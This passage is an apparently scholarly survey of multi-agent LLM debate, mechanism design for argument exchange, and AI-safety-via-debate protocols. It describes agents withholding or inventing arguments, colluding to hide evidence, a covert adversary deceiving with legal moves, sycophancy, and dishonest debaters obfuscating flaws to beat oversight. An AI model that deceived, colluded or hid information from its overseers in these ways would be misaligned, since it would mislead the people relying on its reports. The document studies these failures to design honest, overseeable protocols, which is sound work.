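Suppose five identical agents give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2. Each agent believes the right answer with probability 3/5, so on average three of the five give it. Adding the five answers to the weights therefore brings the right answer's weight to 6 on average and the total to 10, which leaves the expected belief at 0.6. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five agents give the right answer and falls to 0.3 if none do. A sequence of beliefs like this, in which the expected value after each round equals the current value, is called a martingale.

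The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, counting itself. This holds if the agents are identical and all hear one another, but it can fail if some can't hear all the others. For example, if three agents are arranged in a line so that each hears only its neighbors, and only the first answers correctly, their beliefs diverge and the middle agent's belief no longer matches the average.

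Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. In this example, a round of debate before the vote would lower that to about 67%, because agents that have all seen the same answers are more likely to be wrong together.

Expected belief can change when a reasoner learns from evidence. Suppose a reasoner gives a yes-or-no claim a 50% chance and then sees the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. Its belief in the true answer rises to 80% if the test is right and falls to 20% if the test is wrong, so the average rises from 50% to 68%. In Choi and colleagues' model, the other agents' answers come from the same beliefs that the agent already has, so they contain no new evidence. The agents also count answers without considering the reasons for them. The theorem is therefore compatible with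 the completeness proofs for inquiry, where agents have different information and one argument can defeat a conclusion that everyone else accepts.

The experiments used five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies when all the copies saw one another's answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
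| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and two-round debate 73.4%. In a smaller check with three copies of GPT-4 on four tests, debate and voting always scored within two percentage points of each other.

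The average accuracy of individual agents mostly stayed level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. In one of the exceptions, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, which suggests that discussion made its answers worse.

Some earlier reports of gains from debate may have resulted from how researchers extracted final answers from the models' responses. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction method on a school mathematics test, debate beat voting 75% to 67%. When they told the models to put the answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate 94% to 89%.

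### Replies from 2026

Later work mostly accepts the theorem and tries to avoid its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents attach a confidence score to each answer and give confident answers more weight. They proved that expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that more confident answers are more often correct. They also trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to state calibrated confidence and use the confidence of others. On a difficult science test not used in training, accuracy was 35.0% for Qwen and 35.2% for Llama, compared with 33.5% and 29.0% for voting. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) achieves a similar rise in belief by training models to criticise what they read, as long as the criticism favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem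 alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under different assumptions, including one about a correct answer being present at the start.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states exactly when debate beats an initial vote. Debate can lead the group to a right answer that only a minority gave, or that nobody gave, but it can also overturn a vote that was right. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, only a minority is right on 15%, and nobody is right on the remaining 15%. If debate corrects 40% of the questions a minority got right and 10% of those nobody got right, but overturns 5% of the right votes, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 percentage points.

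In their tests, the older Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain from interaction. But debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 percentage points.

Those studies give every agent the same question and the same information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, instead gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini different evidence, which makes the task more like an inquiry. The agents forecast the outcomes of 375 questions from a prediction market. In the split condition, half the documents about each question went to everyone and the rest were divided among the agents. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and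 what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25:

| Evidence | What the agents exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Nothing | 0.206 |
| Split | Forecasts only | 0.211 |
| Split | Forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| Same for all | Forecasts and reasons | 0.193 |

Exchanging forecasts alone did not help, and the small increase in error may be noise. Exchanging reasons as well gave the best result. In the coin example, Bob could work out exactly what Alice had seen from one number, but only because he knew what she would have announced in each case. The researchers' claim that numbers alone could never have added information about the outcome is therefore too strong. Three language models reading different news articles do not know this about one another, so they need to exchange reasons too.

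## Truthfulness when participants have aims of their own

The completeness proofs assume that participants say everything relevant, and even an exchange of numbers works only if they report honestly. A participant with a stake in the answer may prefer to do neither. Suppose the surgeon's agent in the mammogram dialogue works for a clinic that earns a fee for every scan. Only this agent has the rule that pregnancy counts against a mammogram. If it closes instead of opening an inquiry on that rule, nobody will mention the pregnancy, and the dialogue will end with a recommendation to scan.

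Economists study similar problems in mechanism design, which looks for rules that make honesty serve each participant's interest. If such rules worked for inquiry dialogues, we could prove that participants would be truthful and thorough instead of assuming it.

### How much room a protocol leaves for tactics

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, asked how much the result of a dialogue depends on what the agents know and how much on what they choose to say. They concentrated on agents with the strictest attitudes, thoughtful when asserting and skeptical when accepting. Such an agent cannot get a claim accepted if the agent itself has a better argument against it. But its choice of what to say can still change the result. In one example, an agent has two arguments for the same claim. The other agent accepts the claim if the first argument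 is presented first, but starting with the second discloses something that the other agent can use against both arguments, and the claim fails.

A designer who wants agents with rhetorical skill might welcome this scope for tactics, but one who thinks of a dialogue as something like an auction would want the result to depend on what the participants know, not on who says what first. Parsons and colleagues proved that the order of assertions makes no difference if and only if the dialogue meets the union benchmark, meaning that the agents accept exactly the claims that are acceptable given all their beliefs together.

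The proposed remedy is to require agents to assert everything that bears on the subject. But each agent alone knows what information it has, so a protocol that refers only to public information cannot enforce this requirement, and the agent needs a reason to comply.

### Mechanisms and dominant strategies

A mechanism consists of the actions available to each participant and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to you. Your bid affects whether you win, but not what you pay if you do. If the highest rival bid is 65, any bid above 65 wins the item for 65, and a lower bid would miss a gain of 25. If the highest rival bid is 95, you could win only by bidding more than 95, and you would then pay 95 for something worth 90.

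Bidding 90 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, and call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is dominant for everyone. This is a demanding standard, but when a mechanism meets it, participants need not know what the others know or trust them to act sensibly. Strategy-proofness does not cover participants who coordinate.

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies these ideas to arguments. Each agent privately holds a set of arguments, and all agents simultaneously submit some or all of theirs. A program then applies a rule called grounded semantics to determine which arguments to accept. The rule, which Sadowski and Chudziak's program also used, starts with the arguments that nothing defeats and uses them to determine which others to accept. The designer wants the result that would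 follow if every agent submitted all its arguments, which is again the union benchmark.

The later article *Logical mechanism design* (Rahwan and Larson, 2011) states the goal for reasoning in general. A procedure should draw a conclusion from what self-interested agents choose to reveal if and only if the conclusion follows from everything the agents know. This goal combines soundness and completeness without assuming that the agents are honest.

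### When hiding an argument pays

In this invented example, three agents discuss whether a town should reopen a footbridge:

| Argument | Held by |
|---|---|
| A: The bridge should reopen, because it passed its last inspection | Shopkeepers' agent |
| B: That inspection doesn't count, because the inspector never checked the cables | Residents' agent |
| C: The inspector did check the cables, because the inspection log says so | Council's agent |
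| D: The log is unreliable, because someone added that entry a month later | Shopkeepers' agent |

Each argument defeats the one above it. The shopkeepers' agent cares only about getting A accepted.

If every agent submits all its arguments, D stands because nothing defeats it. D defeats C, so B stands and defeats A, and the bridge stays closed. If the shopkeepers' agent withholds D, C stands and defeats B, so A stands and the bridge reopens. The agent has said nothing untrue. Its two arguments, A and D, don't appear to conflict until the other agents supply B and C.

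The pattern comes from Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (2009). They consider agents that each have one focal argument, meaning an argument they want accepted whatever happens to the rest. They prove that revealing all one's arguments is a dominant strategy for every agent if and only if this condition holds:

- If an agent's focal argument fails when the agent reveals everything, it would also fail if the agent withheld any of its arguments, whatever the other agents reveal.

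The footbridge case violates the condition, because withholding D turns failure into success.

The condition is exact, but it mostly restates what strategy-proofness means here, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply. They also give a simpler test based on chains of defeats. An argument indirectly defeats another if an odd number of steps leads from one to the other, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. Agents never gain by hiding arguments if none of them holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats that agent's own focal argument. D is three steps from A, so the shopkeepers' agent fails the test.

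An agent can fail the test and still have no reason to hide anything. Suppose the shopkeepers' agent also had a photograph of the inspector testing the cables. The photograph would defeat B even without the log, so the agent could disclose D and still win.

Running the test on a real group requires knowing which arguments each agent holds, or at least could hold. The theorem also assumes that agents submit their arguments simultaneously. In a dialogue, the others can react, so an agent may have a reason to withhold an argument that is harmless in itself if mentioning it would prompt a damaging reply.

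### When agents can also lie

So far, agents could hide arguments but not invent them. Rahwan and Larson justify this by assuming that an external verifier can check whether an agent could really make an argument, and excludes any agent caught making one up. They compare this to a court that disregards all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. They do not assume the verifier can catch agents hiding arguments, because they consider hiding "almost impossible to detect in practice".

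Rahwan and colleagues then remove the verifier. Honesty is now a dominant strategy if and only if, whenever an agent's focal argument fails after the agent reveals its true arguments, no other set of arguments, real or invented, would have saved it. The simpler test now also requires that no argument the agent lacks directly or indirectly defend its focal argument.

An inquiry will rarely meet this requirement. In the footbridge case, C defends A, and the shopkeepers' agent does not hold C. If the council's agent said nothing, the shopkeepers' agent could invent the log entry and win. People hold inquiries because each of them lacks arguments that others may have, and some of those missing arguments are likely to favour what a participant wants. A language model can also write a plausible defence of almost any claim, so it could invent a practically unlimited number of arguments.

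So the theorems are useful for language models mainly where a verifier exists. A program can often check that a document exists and contains the words a model attributes to it. It is much harder to check that the model has mentioned every relevant document it has seen.

### A reward for full disclosure

These results assume that an agent either holds a whole argument or lacks it. In the mammogram case, each agent had only some of the parts, so neither held either argument. *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry* (Fan and Toni, 2015) covers this kind of case because its two agents exchange individual rules, assumptions and objections.

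Fan and Toni assume that each agent in an inquiry wants to maximise a score. In their broader kind of inquiry, which tests whether a claim withstands objections, the score is

−(number of relevant items the agent holds that are missing from the final record) − (number of items on the record that the agent does not hold).

An item is relevant if it relates to something already on the record. The best possible score is 0. In the *Twelve Angry Men* example, the juror who knows about the witness's poor eyesight would lose a point for keeping quiet about it once the other juror had made it relevant. He would also lose a point for inventing a fact.

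Fan and Toni state that, with these scores, being truthful and thorough is a dominant strategy for both agents. If both follow it, the record will contain everything in their pooled beliefs that relates to the claim. In mechanism design terms, the dialogue implements this outcome. They give a matching result for inquiries that look only for arguments in favour of a claim, where the score ignores undisclosed objections.

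The score penalises an agent for every item on the record that the agent did not hold, even true ones that the other agent contributed. After the jurors' full dialogue, the record contains one item that the first juror did not hold and three that the second did not, so their scores are −1 and −3.

This could discourage an agent from asking useful questions. Suppose one agent holds a rule with two conditions, and the other holds the two facts that satisfy them. If the first agent discloses the rule, the other will supply both facts, and the first agent will lose two points. If it withholds the rule, it will lose at most one point. Fan and Toni's model excludes this problem because it treats the outcome as the union of two sets of contributions and holds one set fixed while the other varies. In a real exchange, each participant responds to what the other says.

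A simple repair is to penalise an agent only for unsupported items it asserts itself. Under this rule, a truthful and thorough agent will always score 0, whatever the other agent does, as long as the dialogue cannot end until every agent has had the chance to add what it still holds.

The repair also shows that the theorem follows almost directly from its premise. Full disclosure gives the best score because the score counts what an agent fails to disclose. The clinic that earns a fee for every scan does not value this score, so the theorem does not apply to its agent. The result is still useful as a target because it specifies something participants could value that would make them behave as the completeness proofs require.

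### What a trained model values

Rahwan and Larson list the agents' preferences as the first open problem for their approach. An agent might want money, or want a judge to accept a particular claim. It might want to look knowledgeable, and so withhold anything that others could reject. It might want to make its opponents look bad.

The proofs depend on what the agents want. If the shopkeepers' agent wanted as many of its arguments accepted as possible, it would have no reason to hide D, because exactly one of its two arguments would be accepted either way. For agents with this aim, Rahwan and Larson tie strategy-proofness to a different condition, that no agent holds two arguments where one directly or indirectly defeats the other. A designer who is wrong about what the agents want may therefore rely on a theorem that doesn't apply to them.

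If a language model can be said to want anything, what it wants is an empirical question. The most relevant evidence so far comes from Mansuri and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models selectively shared clues that supported their own answers, as an agent with a focal argument would. The models may have left out the other clues because they considered them irrelevant, so the behaviour does not show that they meant to mislead anyone, although the group lost the information either way.

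*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* uses a covert adversary to show that a participant can deliberately deceive others while making only legal moves. The adversary was instructed to do this, so the example does not show how often models deceive without being told to.

Unlike a court, which has to take litigants as they are, a developer can choose the rewards used to train a model, and so could reward the behaviour that Fan and Toni's score describes. A transcript alone would not be enough to calculate the score, because half of it depends on what an agent left out. But in a hidden-profile task, the experimenters hand out the private facts, so they know which ones each participant has. A program could then deduct a point for every relevant fact that a model withheld and for every one it made up. This is probably the most practical use of the theorem.

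But a model trained this way might instead learn to repeat every fact in its instructions, which would earn the full reward in the exercise. That would not help much in an inquiry where the model had to draw on knowledge from its earlier training or from a long search, and judge for itself what mattered.

Training on human approval has already had an unintended effect of this sort. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when that makes its answers less accurate. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from several model families and traced it partly to human raters, who favoured agreeable answers. Developers wanted helpful answers and rewarded approval, but the models learned to agree. A sycophantic model would be a poor participant in an inquiry because it would tend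 to withhold its objections.

Promising models a reward in their instructions is easier than training them with one, but there is less reason to expect it to work. In Wynn and colleagues' 2025 experiments, promising a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often models abandoned answers that were already correct.

To apply Fan and Toni's theorem, developers would therefore need to find out whether a given reward produces a model that acts as if it valued full disclosure, including in dialogues unlike the ones it trained on.

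### Two models in a strategy-proof auction

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether language models behave as mechanism design predicts. They used two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, and each negotiation was between copies of the same model.

In the first task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other agent had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

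The agents negotiated in free conversation, in labelled messages such as offers and acceptances, or in labelled messages that a program checked before delivery. The program returned any message that broke the rules, for example by skipping a turn. Each format had 30 trials per model:

| Model | Format | Reached a deal | Average value of deals, as a share of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
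| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Labelled messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Labelled and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The 90% is probably too low. When the researchers read the three failed conversations, they found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed.

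The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent but hardly changed either model's average. One would expect this from a program that checks the form of an offer, not whether the offer is good. The smaller model did little better than an even split in any format.

The second task was an auction like the one above, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. In all 30 auctions with each model, the bidder with the highest value won. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

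Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty does not automatically extend to the models that use it. That seems right, although the inaccurate bids are weak evidence of deception. The winner's own bid does not affect the price, so the smaller model gained nothing by bidding 75 instead of 90 and may simply have made an error.

Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is also ambiguous. The model may have worked out that honesty was its best strategy, or it may have repeated the number in its instructions. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid would help distinguish these explanations, because an honest bid there leaves the winner with no profit. A model that still bid 90 would not be responding to the incentive to bid lower.

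All the auctions ran with the checks switched on, but the checks did not prevent the inaccurate bids. A program that checks only the messages has no access to a bidder's private value, and Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks cannot catch manipulation carried out in valid messages. The auction results would not have revealed the inaccurate bids either, because with both models the item always went to the right bidder. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could replace the model behind an agent and change how honestly it negotiates without noticing any difference.

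These were small models from one developer, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. In a third task, three agents had to divide up jobs, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts.

### Why sincerity does not show in a transcript

Checking honesty from messages was already difficult before language models existed. In the 1990s, researchers designed standard languages to let programs from different companies communicate. One standard, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined messages partly by the sender's state of mind. A program used an "inform" message correctly only if it believed the content.

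Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program follows such a definition. Checking a message's format is trivial, but checking the belief requires a way to tell what a program believes, and Wooldridge wrote that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to programs. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, restated the objection that if beliefs define what a message means, there is no way to ensure that software complies.

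Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with a precise notion of knowledge. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every state the whole system could be in, given the program's current state. Someone who has the code can then try to prove that the program sends "inform" messages only when it knows their content.

This rule is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has a formal description of every situation in which the model might receive the same text. It also differs from truthfulness in an inquiry. In Wooldridge's sense, a program can know only what is true, so an agent that honestly repeated a mistake in a patient's record would break the rule.

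Looking inside the model may help a little, but even the traces of unstated premises that Ni and Zou found are not clearly beliefs.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead of private beliefs, arguing that nobody can determine beliefs uniformly across independently built agents. An agent is then answerable for what it asserts, whatever it believes. If the patient's agent asserts that the patient is not pregnant and a test shows that she is, the agent has broken a commitment. Anyone with the transcript and the test result can tell that it has, but not whether it lied or made a mistake.

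Black and Hunter's commitment stores record what each agent has asserted, so an agent breaks no commitment by staying silent about the pregnancy. A protocol could fix this by treating the close move as a commitment that the agent has nothing relevant left to say. If the patient's file mentions the pregnancy and the agent had access to the file, an auditor could then show that the agent broke its commitment. This would work for information in files that someone can inspect later, but not for something a model learned in training, since there is no list of what it learned to compare with the transcript.

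## Collusion, and protocols that need only one honest participant

The theorems about incentives give conditions under which no participant gains by hiding or inventing arguments on its own. Even when those conditions hold, several participants may gain by acting together.

### Why individual incentives do not stop a coalition

Three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 65. But if the second agrees to bid nothing, the price falls to 40. The first bidder saves 25 and can share it with the second, who would have lost anyway.

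The same thing can happen with arguments. In the footbridge example, the shopkeepers' agent got the bridge reopened by withholding its own argument that an inspection log was unreliable. Suppose a hotel's agent holds that argument instead, and its only aim is to get the town to accept an unrelated proposal for street lights. No agent now holds an argument that harms its own aim, so by Rahwan and colleagues' test, none can gain by hiding arguments alone. But the hotel's agent loses nothing by withholding the argument as a favour to the shopkeepers, who can return the favour when the town discusses the lights.

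Economists call a mechanism group strategy-proof if no coalition can gain by misreporting. This property is much harder to achieve than honesty from individuals, so it matters what a protocol still guarantees once a coalition has formed.

### What one honest participant can secure

Black and Hunter prove their results for two agents that both follow the exhaustive strategy. The result below is deduced from their proofs and does not appear in their article. It assumes that their system extends to larger groups, as they believed it would. Participants speak in a fixed order, everyone sees every move, and a dialogue ends only when all of them close it in succession. A program rejects illegal moves. One participant is truthful and thorough, and the others may coordinate in any way.

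If a warrant inquiry in such a group ends, its verdict on the root argument is the same as a single reasoner would reach by combining the honest participant's beliefs with everything on the public record.

The proof starts from the honest participant's last move, which must be a close. Only closes follow it, so nothing is added to the record afterwards. Suppose the single reasoner's tree contained an objection or reply that the dialogue's tree lacked. The honest participant could have constructed this argument from its own beliefs and the record, and could legally have asserted it, because it would have changed the tree. A thorough participant would not have closed in that position, so the dialogue's tree can't be missing any arguments. It also has no extra arguments, since it contains only those that the record supports.

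Several honest participants may each hold part of an argument whose final rule came from a colluder. The exhaustive strategy lets an agent open an inquiry only on a rule it holds, so the strategy would need a small change to let honest participants also open inquiries on rules already stated in the dialogue.

The colluders therefore cannot close the dialogue early, and they cannot keep out an objection that the honest participant is able to construct. But they still have several ways to influence the verdict:

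- They can withhold what only they know. This may also keep the honest participant from seeing that something it knows is relevant.
- They can invent premises. Only the strategy forbids this, and they are not following it.
- They can choose the root. Since the dialogue judges only the first argument for a claim, colluders who want the claim to fail can put forward a weak one before the honest participant offers a better one.
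- They can keep inventing premises so that the dialogue never ends, much like the stonewallers that Baroni and colleagues describe.

A limit on the total number of moves would prevent an endless dialogue, but it would also let the colluders silence the honest participant. They could open a nested inquiry on a side issue and fill it with invented arguments until the moves ran out.

Giving each participant its own allowance of moves avoids this. If every assertion must add something new to the record, each of the honest participant's assertions discloses at least one of its beliefs, and each inquiry it opens uses one of its rules. An allowance of twice the size of its belief base is therefore enough, not counting the moves for opening the main dialogue and for closing.

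### Invented premises and evidence nobody can forge

Suppose the mammogram dialogue has three participants. The surgeon's agent and a scanning company's agent are colluding to get the scan approved, and the patient's agent is honest. If only the colluders hold the rule that pregnancy counts against a mammogram, they can withhold the rule, and the scan goes ahead. If the patient's agent also holds the rule, it can construct the objection alone, and the colluders cannot block it.

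The colluders can still defeat the objection by inventing a premise. The objection rests on a level 2 belief that the patient is pregnant. The colluders assert at level 1 that she is not, as if a reliable test had shown it. This defeats the objection, so the argument for the mammogram stands again. The patient's agent can save its objection only if it also has level 1 evidence that she is pregnant.

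Now suppose every fact and rule must carry a digital signature from its source, such as a laboratory or the publisher of a guideline. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature also covers the preference level, so the colluders cannot exaggerate how far others should trust an entry. The outcomes are then as follows:

| What the colluders do | Premises can be invented | Premises need signatures |
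|---|---|---|
| Try to close early | The dialogue continues | The dialogue continues |
| Withhold the pregnancy rule, which only they hold | Mammogram | Mammogram |
| Withhold the rule, which the patient's agent also holds | No mammogram | No mammogram |
| Invent a negative pregnancy test | Mammogram, unless the patient's agent has equally trusted evidence | No mammogram |
| Keep inventing premises | The dialogue may never end | The dialogue ends |

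("No mammogram" here means only that the claim in favour of one is not warranted.)

Signatures make the set of possible premises finite again, provided that participants also need a signed rule to open an inquiry. The record can then contain only genuine entries, as in Black and Hunter's soundness proof for argument inquiry. Colluders can still withhold entries, but this matters only when the honest participant has no copy of them. If the honest participant holds every signed entry that bears on the question, the verdict on the root matches the union benchmark.

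A signature shows who issued an entry, not that the entry is true or still applies. A genuine negative test result from last year could do the same damage as an invented one, unless the entry includes its date and the rules account for it. Signatures also can't cover many of the rules people use in argument, because those rules have no issuer to sign them.

### Other protocols for dishonest parties

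Refereed delegation of computation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed in the early 2010s, also relies on one honest participant. A client asks several servers to run the same long program. It knows that at least one server is honest, but not which one. If two servers return different answers, the client asks both for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If those states match, the servers first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The client keeps halving the disputed section until it finds a single disputed step, which it runs itself. For a program with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

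The theorem guarantees the correct result if at least one server is honest. It requires a program that gives the same result every time and a cryptographic way to hold servers to the states they report. If every server returns the same wrong answer, the client has no disagreement to investigate. An inquiry is harder to referee than a program because the client can't rerun a step to check a private premise, such as whether a patient is pregnant.

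The one-honest-participant result also assumed that everyone sees the same record. If participants relay messages, colluders could show different records to different participants. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how to make all honest participants accept the same message from a sender, and accept the message actually sent if the sender is honest. Without signatures, this is possible only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, even when messages arrive reliably and on time.

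Three participants are too few to reach agreement reliably if one of them may lie. Suppose Bob hears "attack" from Alice, while Carol tells him that Alice said "retreat". Bob cannot tell whether Alice gave them different messages or Carol is lying. With four participants, he can resolve the conflict by following the majority of the reports. If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, Carol cannot misreport what Alice said, and the protocol works however many participants are faulty. But Byzantine agreement only ensures that honest participants share the same record, which may still contain lies.

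Multi-prover proofs, introduced by Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson in 1988, require only the verifier to be honest. Two provers may agree on a plan in advance, but they cannot communicate once the verifier starts asking questions. For example, suppose they claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one country. Their answers must match if it asks both about the same country, and differ if it asks about neighbours.

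Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so each has to answer from a fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, some pair of questions will expose them, and the verifier can repeat the test until it is very likely to have asked such a pair. If the provers could talk, they would choose colours to suit each pair. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that this kind of questioning can verify any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

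Participants in an inquiry cannot stay apart throughout, because they need to build arguments from one another's contributions. But someone could question them separately before the discussion starts, when they cannot yet adjust their answers to what others have said.

Competition between parties can sometimes replace isolating them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered parties who know the relevant facts, which they can withhold but not falsify. If, for every wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the decision that full information supports, that party has a reason to disclose whatever would correct the mistake. The decision-maker then reaches the right decision even if it takes the evidence at face value.

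In the mammogram case, an insurer that would have to pay for the scan might play this role. It would disclose the pregnancy and the rule if it knew them. The guarantee fails if the insurer doesn't know the rule, or if the scanning company pays it to keep quiet.

### AI debate

AI debate is an attempt to use opposed interests to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

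"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A warrant inquiry would examine every relevant objection, but a debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters choose their best moves, that line should be enough to show who is right.

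Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. For every problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for whom perfect play in the debate leads to the right answer.

Counting the primes up to a very large number shows how this works. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds instead of a count over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

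The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Applying it to real systems requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute.

Debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed isn't useful if the coin is never revealed. Their first experiment, in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, met this condition. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing real pixels. Accuracy in the debates fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to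 one false answer in advance.

### Debaters with limited computing power

An honest debater may lose if telling the truth takes too much computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the work is.

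That version also uses cross-examination, in which the debaters and judge can question separate copies of a debater that do not communicate with each other, as in a multi-prover proof. Because the provers compete, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results hold for computations that consult human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. The best-known theorems about interactive proofs do not hold for such computations.

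Another version allows for people who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as flawed. She must estimate the probability that a human rater would agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions, not on the length of the review.

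These protocols take more work because Alice must write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full. Breaking a claim into parts and examining only one, as in the prime-counting example, would take less work. But Alice could then hide a flaw where neither debater can find it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly confirm that the number is not prime, but he has no practical way to find a factor, so he does not know which interval to challenge.

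*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task to deal with this. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. If one factor is hidden in one of ten intervals, he can give each interval a 10% chance of containing it. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She gains by identifying an error, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot expect to gain much.

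An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to the parts and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong when each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. (An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which affected the main theorem, and the researchers have since corrected the mistake.) If Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a strategy that keeps her average score low and takes only moderately more computation than hers. His strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions.

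*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these limitations. In its protocol, Alice says which parts are true, and Bob either picks one to examine or objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 actually support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has at least a 26% chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, so Bob could object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

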